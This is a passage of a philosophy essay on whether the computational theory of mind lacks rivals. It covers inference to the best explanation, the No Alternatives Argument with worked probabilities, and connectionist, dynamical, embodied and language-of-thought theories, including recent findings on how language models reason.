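Working on a theory requires much less than believing it. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, lists reasons to work on a theory that have nothing to do with whether it is true. A young physicist may pick a popular theory because it offers better job prospects, and a whole discipline may do well to develop the theory it has before starting a tedious search for others. Dawid thinks such reasons have limited force, and that the best reason to work on a theory is that it will probably succeed. But when there is only one theory to test, a low chance of success may be enough.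 A psychologist in 1975 could sensibly test the hypothesis-testing model of concept learning while expecting it to fail.

Provisional acceptance lies between the two. A psychologist who accepts a theory provisionally uses it to explain things and plans her research around it, but stays ready to drop it. She doesn't have to think it is probably true, but she must accept what it implies for as long as she uses it.

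Being "provisionally committed", in Fodor's phrase, requires acceptance in this sense. Working on a theory isn't enough, because a researcher can test a model that includes inner representations without being committed to their existence. Fodor doesn't need belief, since he allows the commitment to lapse if we stop taking the theories seriously. His point is largely that psychologists who explain Ruth's walk to the station by a calculation cannot consistently deny that she has anything to calculate with. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stronger reading of his conclusion, the third premise would have to let us infer what is in people's heads from the state of psychology in 1975.

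### The best of a bad lot

The best-known objection to this kind of reasoning comes from the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He argued against treating abduction, or inference to the best explanation, as a rule that everyone ought to follow. People who use the rule can compare only the theories that somebody has proposed, and the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the winner is probably true, they must already think that the truth is more likely than not to be among the proposed theories, which they cannot learn by comparing them.

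If Fodor is right that the computational theory of mind has no rival, it is the best theory available however poor it is. Its being the best is then no reason to accept it, and the case for it depends entirely on how plausible it is in its own right. Fodor claims only that it is remotely plausible.

A defender might reply that we have to choose from the theories available. Fodor's epigraph from Lyndon Johnson suggests this reply, since a country needs some president or other. Van Fraassen answered that circumstances can force a person to act on the best available option, but not to believe that it is a good one. In an example he borrowed from William James, a walker in the mountains must either jump over a crevasse or stay out for the night, and either a fall or exposure would almost certainly kill her. She jumps. This is reasonable even if she thinks she will probably fall, so we can infer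 very little about her beliefs from her jump. Van Fraassen thought the same of scientists who stake their careers on a theory. They may consider their lives well spent if they end up showing where the theory goes wrong.

The walker has to do something before dark, but a psychologist studying concept learning has no such deadline. If asked how people learn concepts, she can say she doesn't know and keep running experiments. The comparison with a president therefore supports working on the computational theory but gives little reason to accept it.

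Van Fraassen thought a person could rationally come to believe a theory because it explains something, but he denied that reason compels anyone else to believe it. That denial matters for Fodor because he writes that *we* are provisionally committed, and he means to include readers who would rather wait.

Peter Lipton, a defender of inference to the best explanation, replied that we can always compare a theory with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so the lot cannot be bad. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with the case of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that a burglar broke in explains all this, while the bare denial that a burglar broke in explains none of it. The burglar hypothesis is therefore automatically the better explanation of the two, but so is any other hypothesis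 that could account for the mess when compared with its own denial. "The mind does not compute" is also a bare denial, so its failure to explain why Ruth walked to the station does not count in favor of the computational theory.

Dellsén concludes that defenders of the rule should reformulate it, for example by requiring the best explanation to also be good enough by some absolute standard. "Remotely plausible" would be a very low standard. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, instead requires people to have certain justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations before using the rule. He says they can therefore use it only relatively late in an inquiry. It is hard to argue that psychologists had got that far by 1975, when philosophers had been discussing the computational theory for only about fifteen years.

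### Theories that nobody had thought of

The worry that there are theories we haven't thought of is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that besides the hypotheses we can compare there are "probably a thousand more" that are equally possible but that we cannot conceive of. Physicists had asked whether light was a swarm of projectiles or a wave, and Pierre Duhem wondered why it could not be something else.

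The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). As Brigandt (2007) summarises it in a review, the evidence scientists had has repeatedly supported some alternative equally well that nobody had conceived of, so we should expect the same to be true of us. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* gives the example of general relativity, which can explain all the data that Newton had, although nobody thought of it until the early twentieth century. A contemporary of Newton who called Newton's theory of gravity the only remotely plausible one might have been right about the theories written down by then, but would have overlooked general relativity because nobody had conceived of it.

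Kyle Stanford thinks the problem is worst where scientists argue by elimination, listing the possible hypotheses and ruling them out until one remains. Fodor argued for the computational theory in roughly this way, setting aside each rival he knew of.

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, contends that Kyle Stanford's argument from history gives no evidence that the theories scientists accept *now* are likely to have rivals no one has conceived. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, thinks some theories are more likely than others to have such rivals. He offers the analogy of someone who has never seen a pink elephant. This is weak evidence that there are none, but it becomes stronger if she knows that a diligent search has also failed. To assess a theory, he considers how long scientists have accepted it and how their community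 works.

Someone who takes the worry seriously can suspend judgement without giving up the theory's benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen himself advises us to believe no more and no less than we need to take full advantage of a theory. He thinks it is enough to believe what the theory implies about observable things. A psychologist who follows this advice could use the hypothesis-testing model to predict which sorting rules people will learn fastest, and remain agnostic about whether those people have any hypotheses in their heads.

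This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the third premise, because such a psychologist has a theory and uses it, but is not committed to mental representations.

Fodor would answer that a psychologist who suspends judgement can predict choices and learning but cannot explain them, because the explanations refer to what people represent. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants an explanation now, but the third premise does not show that we should want one whatever its faults. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* raises the practical worry that science might work less well if researchers generally felt obliged not to believe their best theories. Even so, one psychologist may suspend judgement without telling her colleagues to do the same.

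### When failing to find a rival is evidence

Psychologists' failure to find a rival theory can be evidence about the mind, as Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They had string theory in mind, which physicists cannot yet test directly and which many of them trust partly because they have found no alternative.

Their theorem concerns whether a theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. A theory can be empirically adequate without being true. Evidence "confirms" a claim, in their technical sense, if it raises the claim's probability by any amount.

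The proof goes through a quantity that nobody knows, the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If there are few, scientists are more likely to search and find none. If there are few, the theory they already have is also more likely to be adequate. Finding none is therefore a sign that there are few, and so indirectly a sign that the theory is adequate. Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

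- Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists have found none tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the problem, which covers the scientists' cleverness and resources too, is independent of how many alternatives exist.
- More alternatives never make it likelier that scientists will find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
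- More alternatives never make the existing theory more likely to be adequate.
- There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both with some probability, such that the smaller number makes it strictly likelier both that scientists find none and that the theory is adequate.

It follows that scientists' failure to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we are not certain that there are.

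Suppose we give a theory a probability of 0.2. We think the chance of finding no rival is 0.6 if the theory is adequate and 0.3 if it is not. Scientists search and find none. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

> (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3.

This is a real gain, but the theory is still twice as likely to be inadequate as adequate, so we should not believe it.

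One set of invented assumptions that produces these figures shows what they depend on.

| | No rival exists | Several rivals exist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the search | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance that scientists find none | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the theory is adequate | 0.5 | 0.125 |

When scientists find no rival, the probability that none exists rises from 0.2 to about 0.56, which raises the theory's probability from 0.2 to one third. If they barely looked, and would have missed existing rivals nine times out of ten, the theory's probability rises only to about 0.21. If they searched so well that they could not have missed a rival, it rises to 0.5 and no further, because even a theory without rivals may be wrong.

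It also matters whether the problem has few solutions. If we start 98 per cent sure that several rivals exist, and keep the rest of the table unchanged, the theory's probability rises only from about 0.13 to 0.16.

Scientists may also find no rivals because the problem is too hard for them. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and that they would miss existing rivals 40 per cent of the time if it is too hard and never if it isn't. This averages out to the 0.2 in the table. When they find none, the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 0.5 to 0.72. The theory's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.33, which is a smaller absolute increase but a larger proportional one. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that the failure to find rivals may confirm the problem's difficulty more than it confirms the theory, and that the comparison depends on how we measure confirmation.

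### Criticism of the theorem

Menon (2018) objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the theorem cannot guarantee more than a negligible gain, and the case of the scientists who barely looked shows that he is right. He also argues that the gain becomes significant only if we choose implausible initial probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that these probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. That may be true in particle physics, but it makes the argument depend on the field's past success.

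Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s (2015) No Alternatives Argument*, disputes the link between the number of alternatives and the theory's chance of being adequate. Dawid and colleagues defend the link by arguing that scientists have no perfectly reliable way of picking the right theory when false ones also fit the data. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists work out a theory for reasons rather than drawing one at random, and that it is unclear why the number of theories they never considered should affect its probability. A reader who agrees with him can put 0.2 in both columns of the table's last row, and the theory's probability will then stay at 0.2 whatever the result of the search.

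Van Basshuysen also offers a less convincing counterexample. Ten hypotheses each have a probability of 0.1, and five imply some background claim while five imply its negation. Ruling out one of the first five makes the background claim less likely, and he argues that this should count against the remaining four. But the background claim became less likely only because we ruled out that hypothesis, so he counts the same evidence twice. If we count it once, the nine remaining hypotheses rise equally, to about 0.11 each.

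### Psychology in 1975

Most cognitive scientists of the time were not searching very hard for a rival, because they were building models in which the mind manipulates symbols. Behaviourists had good reason to want a non-computational account of choice and learning, and had worked on one for decades. Their failure to produce a convincing rival is therefore better evidence that there isn't one, although they were searching only among theories that avoid inner states.

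There was also little reason to think that the problem had few solutions. A new theory in particle physics has to fit much of established physics, which excludes most proposals. Psychologists had no comparable body of theory to restrict their guesses about learning or choice.

Dawid holds that a lack of known alternatives is not significant evidence for a theory by itself, partly because scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough to find them. This evidence needs support from the field's record. If earlier theories without known rivals usually passed their tests, the scientists are probably good at noticing rivals. Physicists could appeal to such a record when they trusted the Higgs mechanism, years before the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012. Psychology's record instead gave reason for doubt, since behaviourism had also once seemed to many philosophers to have no serious rival.

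A theory also gains support when it unexpectedly solves problems it was not meant to solve. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) repeats the requirement that at least two of these three arguments work together. The computational theory has had some unexpected success, because psychologists found Turing's account of rote calculation useful for perception and speech as well. But Dawid warns that a theory may solve several problems because the problems are connected. Fodor treats perception and choice as kinds of reasoning, so it is not very surprising that a theory of reasoning seems to fit them.

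Whatever support there was in 1975 went mainly to the broad version of the computational theory. Dawid and colleagues point out that physicists who found no alternative to the Higgs mechanism trusted the general mechanism but had no particular confidence in any one model of it. Similarly, the lack of non-computational theories was some evidence that the mind computes somehow, but weaker evidence that it computes over inner sentences. Dawid and colleagues also count theories that make identical predictions as one theory, so their theorem gives no reason to prefer inner sentences to another medium that would produce the same behaviour.

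The case for working on the computational theory was much better, and it did not require anyone to stop looking for alternatives. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), a critique of Dawid's arguments, favours developing many competing theories. This would have been good advice for Fodor's supporters too, because a failure to find rivals is strong evidence only if people have seriously looked for them.

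## Rival theories proposed since 1975

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the success of neural networks in the 1980s persuaded many researchers that the classical version of the computational theory was no longer "the only game in town". In the 1990s others tried to explain the mind through the mathematics of continuous change, or through how a living body interacts with its surroundings. Some of these researchers deny only that the mind computes over sentence-like symbols, so the only rivals to the broad version of the computational theory come from those who deny that the mind computes at all.

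### Neural networks

Each connection in a neural network has a *weight*, a positive or negative number that represents its strength. One unit's influence on another is the first unit's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The second unit adds up all the influences on it and, in the simplest networks, switches on if the total reaches a threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* uses a threshold of 0.65 as its example.

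Suppose that one input unit is on for red cards and off for black ones, and another is on for circles and off for squares. The output unit should switch on when a card belongs in the pile. Both weights start at 0.3. A red circle produces a total of 0.6, so the output stays off. If red circles do belong in the pile, this is an error, and the network corrects it by the *delta rule*:

> change of weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activity

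With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0) × 1, to 0.4. A red circle now produces 0.8, which switches the output on, while a red square or a black circle produces only 0.4. The network has learned to pick out red circles, but it contains no sentence that states the rule.

Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of such networks, proved that the delta rule always finds suitable weights eventually if any exist. None exist for Fodor's example, in which red circles and black squares belong together. A black square activates neither input, so the total is zero, and the output can switch on only if its threshold is zero or lower. Red squares and black circles each activate one input and must leave the output off, so both weights must be below the threshold. A red circle activates both inputs, but the sum of two weights below such a threshold is also below it, so the output stays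 off when it should switch on.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publicised limits of this kind in 1969. Funding moved elsewhere, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical researchers faced little competition for over a decade. Fodor was writing in the middle of that period, when hardly anybody was working on a network theory of learning, so his failure to find one was weak evidence that there couldn't be one.

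A layer of "hidden" units between input and output solves this problem. One hidden unit can respond only to red circles and another only to black squares, and the output can switch on if either responds. Minsky and Papert had guessed that nobody would be able to train such networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to do it with *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error and adjusts the weights leading into it.

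There was now a second theory of concept learning. Fodor could say that a change in the network's weights is just the confirmation of a hypothesis under another name, as he had said of habit strength. But the network has no symbols in which to express a hypothesis, so its supporters need another explanation of why people learn a rule faster in its positive form.

Neural networks do well where rule-following programs tend to break down. A network that has learned to recognise donkeys will probably still recognise one from a slightly faulty description, and it often keeps working after losing some of its connections. But networks resemble the brain less than they seem to. Real neurons differ a great deal from one another, and a real synapse can't switch from exciting a neighbouring neuron to inhibiting it, as a network's weight may do during training. Classical theorists have no advantage here,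 because nobody has a well-supported account of how neurons would carry out Turing-style computation.

Most connectionists, or supporters of the network approach, accept that the mind computes and represents things, so their dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn was only about the classical version of the computational theory.

### The dilemma of 1988

A network might have one unit that represents "A and B" and another that represents "A". If the two have often been active together, the first comes to excite the second, and the network infers A from "A and B". This connection does not enable it to infer C from "C and D". Likewise, a network may have a unit for John's loving Mary but none for Mary's loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that such a network could have any assortment of unrelated thoughts, and that nobody has found a mind like that. They were prepared to bet that animals don't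 have such minds either. They thought that a creature that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as an account of how the brain carries out classical computation, since a digital computer is a network too. *Systematicity redux* states the dilemma this creates for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a language of thought out of units, they have no alternative to Fodor's theory.

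David Chalmers found a gap in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument in 1993. They agree that a network can be systematic when it implements a classical machine, so being a network does not in itself prevent systematicity. Their examples give each thought its own unit, which leaves out networks where a thought is a pattern of activity across many units and the same units take part in many thoughts. A connectionist could escape the dilemma with such a network if its patterns had structure and it did not implement a classical machine.

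### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky proposed a rival theory in 1990. He represents both the things in a thought and the roles they play as lists of numbers, and combines the lists by multiplication.

| | Numbers |
|---|---|
| John | 1, 1 |
| Mary | 1, −1 |
| the one who loves | 1, 1 |
| the one who is loved | 1, −1 |

To make John the lover, we multiply each of John's numbers by each of the lover's numbers, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1. To make Mary the beloved, we do the same with her numbers and get 1, −1, −1, 1. Adding the two lists, place by place, gives the thought that John loves Mary:

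> 2, 0, 0, 2

The same procedure gives 2, 0, 0, −2 for the thought that Mary loves John. Four units can hold either thought, and no unit or group of units stands for John.

The network can still recover the information. To identify the lover, it multiplies each number in the first pair by the matching number in the lover's pair, adds the results, and halves the sum. It then does the same with the second pair. This turns 2, 0, 0, 2 into 1, 1, which is John, and 2, 0, 0, −2 into 1, −1, which is Mary. Networks can also transform the whole pattern without taking it apart first, for example from an active sentence to a passive one.

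In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor objected that Smolensky's lists of numbers encode classical trees, which are diagrams of the parts of a thought and their arrangement. In a classical machine, the symbol JOHN is physically present whenever JOHN LOVES MARY is, so it can cause things to happen. Smolensky's network doesn't meet this condition, and Fodor thought that it therefore either borrows its systematicity from the trees or leaves it unexplained. Smolensky answered that the numbers cause the network's behavior and that the tree describes them, often only approximately.

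It also seems fair to object to Smolensky that being a network doesn't explain why all human thinkers are systematic. He shows that a network can be systematic, but a modeller could as easily build one that isn't. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued that the classical theory has the same problem. Somebody could write a classical program whose syntax allows JOHN only before the verb and MARY only after it. The program would manipulate structured symbols by rules but couldn't represent Mary loving John. Classical theorists have to add the assumption that the mind's syntax has no such restriction, and if they may add assumptions, so may connectionists.

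### What deep networks now do

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity by experiment, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They invented small languages in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means that the preceding circle appears three times, then "dax fep" means three red circles. People saw a few examples, then had to interpret new combinations, and got about four in five right. A neural network did about as well. Lake and Baroni had first trained it on many such languages, changing the meanings each time so that memorising them would not help. They had also included typical human mistakes in the training, so it is less impressive that the network later made similar ones.

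Neural networks have since become far more capable. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary English. The best models of 2026 are considerably stronger. Neural networks can carry out long chains of structured reasoning, so the old argument that only a machine designed to follow logical rules could do this has failed.

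How they manage it is a separate matter. Yukang Yang, Declan Campbell and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave Llama 3, a language model released by Meta, rows of arbitrary words arranged in a pattern such as A-B-A, and asked it to complete a new row. They then swapped pieces of internal activity between prompts to see which pieces changed the answer, and found three stages:

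1. Components in the early layers convert each word into something like a variable, according to how it relates to the other words in the row.
2. Components in the middle layers continue the pattern over these variables.
3. Components in the later layers look up the word that goes with the predicted variable.

This closely resembles the device that reasons by modus ponens, which also works on "P" and "Q" whatever they stand for. The model acquired it by learning to predict text, without anyone designing it in. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn can take it as a network implementing a classical process. That would preserve their dilemma, but it would also mean that ordinary training can produce such a process in a system that starts without symbols, which neither side predicted in 1988.

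The same kind of model may use different methods on other tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. So neither a correct answer nor a sensible explanation reveals the process that produced the answer.

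A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by her early teens, while the largest language models train on trillions. The models may have reached the same abilities in a way that she could not, which limits what they can show about people. This matters less for Fodor's argument, because he asked only that a rival theory be remotely plausible. It is at least remotely plausible that people reason with a trained network that has no classical machine built into it.

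Some researchers no longer treat inner-language and neural-network theories as competitors. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues propose that people reason about each other's thoughts in a special-purpose inner programming language with words such as "knows" and "wants". Other groups train networks on such reasoning or search existing language models for the circuits responsible for it. Chandra and colleagues call this work complementary to theirs. Researchers can ask how a network could implement a given inner language, or which inner language, if any, a given network implements.

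### The steam engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder challenged the no-rival claim directly in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example was a device that controls steam engines. An engine that drives mill machinery should run at a constant speed, but its speed varies with the steam pressure and the number of machines in use. Somebody or something has to keep adjusting the throttle valve, which controls the flow of steam.

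A computational governor would do this in steps:

1. Measure the speed of the engine's flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed. If they match, go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure and calculate how much it should change.
4. Calculate the adjustment to the valve that would produce this change.
5. Adjust the valve and go back to step 1.

James Watt's governor of the late eighteenth century controls an engine's speed without following a sequence of steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage closes the throttle valve as the arms rise and opens it as they fall. The engine then slows down or speeds up, which moves the arms again.

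Van Gelder described the governor with a differential equation, which gives the acceleration of the arms at each moment:

> acceleration of θ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r × (rate of change of θ)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the speed of the engine, n depends on the gears, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. The speed of the engine affects how the angle changes, and the angle affects how the speed changes through the valve. A system whose quantities continuously affect how one another change is called a *dynamical system*. Van Gelder suggested that the mind may be one too, and that, like the governor, it may work without representing or computing anything.

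William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. He argued that the angle carries information about the speed and that the valve uses this information, which is why engineers put the arms there. A psychology blogger who had long liked van Gelder's argument wrote in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that reading Bechtel had raised doubts about part of it. The angle can also misrepresent the speed. If a rusty hinge holds the arms up while the engine slows down, the valve stays nearly closed, as it would if the engine were running fast.

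Van Gelder had an answer prepared, which was that the angle corresponds to the speed only when the governor has settled down. We can check this with his equation. When the arms are at rest, their acceleration and rate of change are both zero, and the equation reduces to

> cos θ = g / (l × (nω)²)

The arms of a centrifugal governor, if half a metre long, settle at about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and at about 57 degrees when it turns at 6. If the speed jumps from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 38 degrees for a moment. Van Gelder is right about the mathematics, but a thermometer also takes time to settle, and we still say it represents the temperature.

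Even if the angle is a representation, it might not follow that the governor computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating on or off. The strip carries information and the thermostat acts on it, yet we wouldn't ordinarily call this computing. Others would, such as a commenter on the blog post *Feedback Control without Information Processing*, who argued that the governor transforms information twice, from engine speed into the angle of an arm and from there into the opening or closing of a valve. Van Gelder used "computation" to mean manipulating symbols according to rules. The governor certainly doesn't do that, so it is a counterexample to the classical picture of control. Whether it is also a counterexample to the broad version depends largely on how much we count as computing.

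Van Gelder's psychological example was a family of models of choice developed by James Townsend and Jerome Busemeyer. In these models, Ruth's preference would drift back and forth as she thinks of the roadworks, then the rain, then her shoes, until it has moved far enough towards the bus or towards walking for her to act. Unlike a table of expected values, the models predict how long she will take to decide and how her choice may change if she has to hurry. This is an improvement on Fodor's model. But Ruth's preference still moves because she thinks about missing a train, which may never happen, so the models still need representations of what is absent.

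Van Gelder and his colleague Robert Port also objected that a Turing-style model leaves out time, since the same program can run on fast or slow machinery. Classical theorists can answer this objection by specifying how long each step takes, and many do. Port and van Gelder added that mental activity is continuous, whereas computation proceeds in steps. But the voltages in a laptop also change continuously, and the best description of how it runs a spreadsheet is still in steps. So we can't determine from physics alone whether the best description of thinking is too.

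### Embodied and enactive theories

Researchers in the *embodied* programme explain mental abilities by the continuous interaction of brain, body and environment. A well-known case is an error that babies make at about nine months. An experimenter hides a toy several times at place A, and the baby reaches for it there. When the experimenter then hides it at place B in full view, the baby reaches for A again after a short delay. Jean Piaget, who discovered the error, took it to show that the baby didn't yet understand that objects exist independently of the baby's own actions.

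Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and their colleagues proposed that earlier reaches cause the A-not-B error, in which a baby who has repeatedly found a toy at A still reaches there after seeing it hidden at B. Each reach towards A leaves a trace in the system that plans movements. Seeing the toy at B pulls the next reach towards B, but this pull fades during the delay before she reaches, while the trace remains. They predicted that anything that made reaching feel different from before would weaken the trace. When they stood the baby up between the A trials and the B trials, or changed the weight of her arms, she made the error less often. If the error came from a mistaken belief about the toy, it is hard to see why the weight of her arms would affect it.

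This is good evidence that the baby's beliefs don't explain her error, but weaker evidence against computation. Thelen and Smith model the planning system mathematically, as a field of activity with a peak wherever the baby is about to reach, and a computationalist can say that the peak represents a place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies more generally that computational models can include sensory inputs and motor outputs, and that a theory can emphasise the body and still posit computation inside the head. Some supporters of the embodied programme would agree, because they only want a larger role for the body. Others, such as Anthony Chemero, want to replace computation altogether.

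Enactive theorists depart furthest from the computational theory. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch founded enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and later enactivists have tied the mind closely to the processes by which an organism keeps itself alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it needs sugar to survive. Enactivists say that sugar is good for the bacterium only because of that need, and that nothing is good or bad for a machine that merely manipulates symbols. Colombo's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists them among the critics who consider the computational theory a misguided approach to living minds, so their theory rivals even the broad version.

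They have a plausible account of why things matter to organisms, which Fodor's theory takes for granted when it starts from what Ruth wants. They have had less success explaining thoughts about what isn't there. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that problems involving absent, merely possible or very abstract things are "representation-hungry". Ruth's missed train is both absent and merely possible. The bacterium has sugar all around it, and the baby has just seen the toy, so neither case shows how a creature could take account of a missed train without representing it.

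### From the only game to the best game

In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the language of thought in the paper *The best game in town*. The title implies that the theory has rivals, which Fodor denied. Porot and Mandelbaum write in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that recent defenders treat the language of thought as a working hypothesis with competitors. They also allow that people may have several such languages, alongside maps, images and other formats.

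Quilty-Dunn and colleagues identify a language of thought by six marks:

- **Separate parts.** We can take "red" out of the phrase "a red dog", but not out of a picture of a red dog, because the patch that shows the colour also shows the shape.
- **Independence of role and filler.** Ann is the same element in "Ann drove Bob" and "Bob drove Ann", although her role changes.
- **Predicates that apply to things.** "Pigs fly" applies "fly" to pigs, and the result is true or false.
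- **Logical operators**, such as "not", "or" and "if".
- **Inference that depends on form**, and that happens automatically in many parts of the mind.
- **Abstract content.** A symbol can stand for justice, which is difficult to draw.

A system may lack one or two of these. The claim is that they tend to occur together, so finding one makes the others more likely.

Some of the evidence comes from tests in which toddlers and animals look for a reward hidden under a cup. In the version with four cups, the experimenter hides one sticker in the first pair and one in the second, then shows that one cup of the first pair is empty. A child who reasons "it's in this one or that one; it's not in this one; so it's in that one" will choose the other cup of that pair every time. A child who only avoids the empty cup will choose that other cup a third of the time. A child who imagines one arrangement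 of the stickers and takes it for the truth will think she knows where both are, and will choose the right cup about half of the time. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found in 2016 that children from about three years old did well on this task and that younger ones did not.

Other evidence comes from adults' quick, unreflective judgements. Take the argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly." The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. People are on average slower to call a conclusion false when it follows than when it doesn't, even if the experimenter tells them to ignore the logic and gives them another task to do at the same time. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer that automatic thinking is sensitive to logical form. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues had already traced such effects to superficial features that valid arguments often share, in *Logical intuition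 is not really about logic* (2022). If they are right, people are still responding to form, but not to the form that makes an argument valid.

The best evidence may be the success of probabilistic languages of thought, which let researchers calculate with Fodor's model of concept learning. The learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability that falls with its length in the inner language, and revises it by Bayes' theorem. Suppose each extra symbol halves the starting probability, and the learner assumes the experimenter's signal is wrong one time in ten. "Red" has one symbol, "red and circle" has three, and "red and circle, or black and square" has seven. She sees each of the four kinds of card once, and then a second black square.

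| Hypothesis | After four cards | After a second black square |
|---|---|---|
| red | 22% | 7% |
| red and circle | 50% | 15% |
| red and circle, or black and square | 28% | 78% |

After four cards, the learner still prefers a shorter hypothesis and treats the mismatch as a mistake, even though only the longest hypothesis fits all four. She changes her mind after one more card. Researchers can compare such predictions with how quickly people learn, and have used such models for number concepts, causal judgements and social rules. Chandra and colleagues use a similar argument for their language of "knows" and "wants". A diagram of one social situation has a fixed number of people, but a language can describe situations with any number of people thinking about each other's thoughts.

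These models need an inner language in which to measure the length of a hypothesis. They don't show that people consider hypotheses one by one, and a network could in principle arrive at the same probabilities without explicitly representing any of the hypotheses.

Several commentators published replies together with the paper. Carey, whose experiment was part of the paper's evidence, denied that there was good evidence of logical inference in animals or in children who don't yet speak. If she is right, the six marks may occur together only in creatures that have learned a public language, and this language could be what brings them together. Sam McGrath and colleagues asked whether the marks are signs of a language of thought or are what a language of thought consists in. If they are only signs, some underlying mechanism must explain why they go together, and nobody has said what it is.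 If they are all there is to a language of thought, any neural network that has them has a language of thought, so the network can't be an alternative to one.

Chalmers's objection bears directly on Fodor's argument. He distinguished the claim that the mind contains structured representations from the claim that it computes by applying rules to symbols. In his view, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend only the first, whereas classical theorists and connectionists disagreed about the second. The evidence Quilty-Dunn and colleagues give does mostly concern what people and animals represent, apart from the slow judgements about penguins. Smolensky's connectionist patterns also have separable roles and fillers, so such structure is not unique to classical theories.

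Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, builds a theory on much the same distinction. He argues that the classical version requires digital symbols, which a processor handles by their form alone, and that neurons don't work this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn would answer that neuroscience shows only how the brain implements its computations. Piccinini replies that a procedure can run only on a system with the right components, so evidence about the components is also evidence about the procedure. He doesn't rely on the popular argument that brains work in parallel and computers don't, which he finds dubious because ordinary computers are massively parallel at the level of their circuits. He concludes that some human thought has a sentence-like structure, probably closely connected to natural language, but that the brain processes it by non-digital computation that is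 sensitive to much besides syntax.

Piccinini argues for this view by elimination and doesn't offer a detailed model of it, so his argument is open to the same doubts as Fodor's argument from the lack of a rival. Classical theorists add that neuroscientists still know little about how neural tissue carries out reasoning. But even if Piccinini has not ruled out the classical version, he has described an at least remotely plausible rival that keeps inner sentences.

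### Broad and safe, or classical and contested

Nearly all these theorists accept that the mind computes in some sense. Chalmers defends a version of this view that is very hard to refute. He holds that a physical system carries out a computation if the causal pattern among its parts matches the pattern in a computational model. Like Putnam, he also defines a mental state by its place in such a pattern. It follows almost directly from these two definitions that the mind computes, whether it is a Turing-style machine, a neural network or something else.

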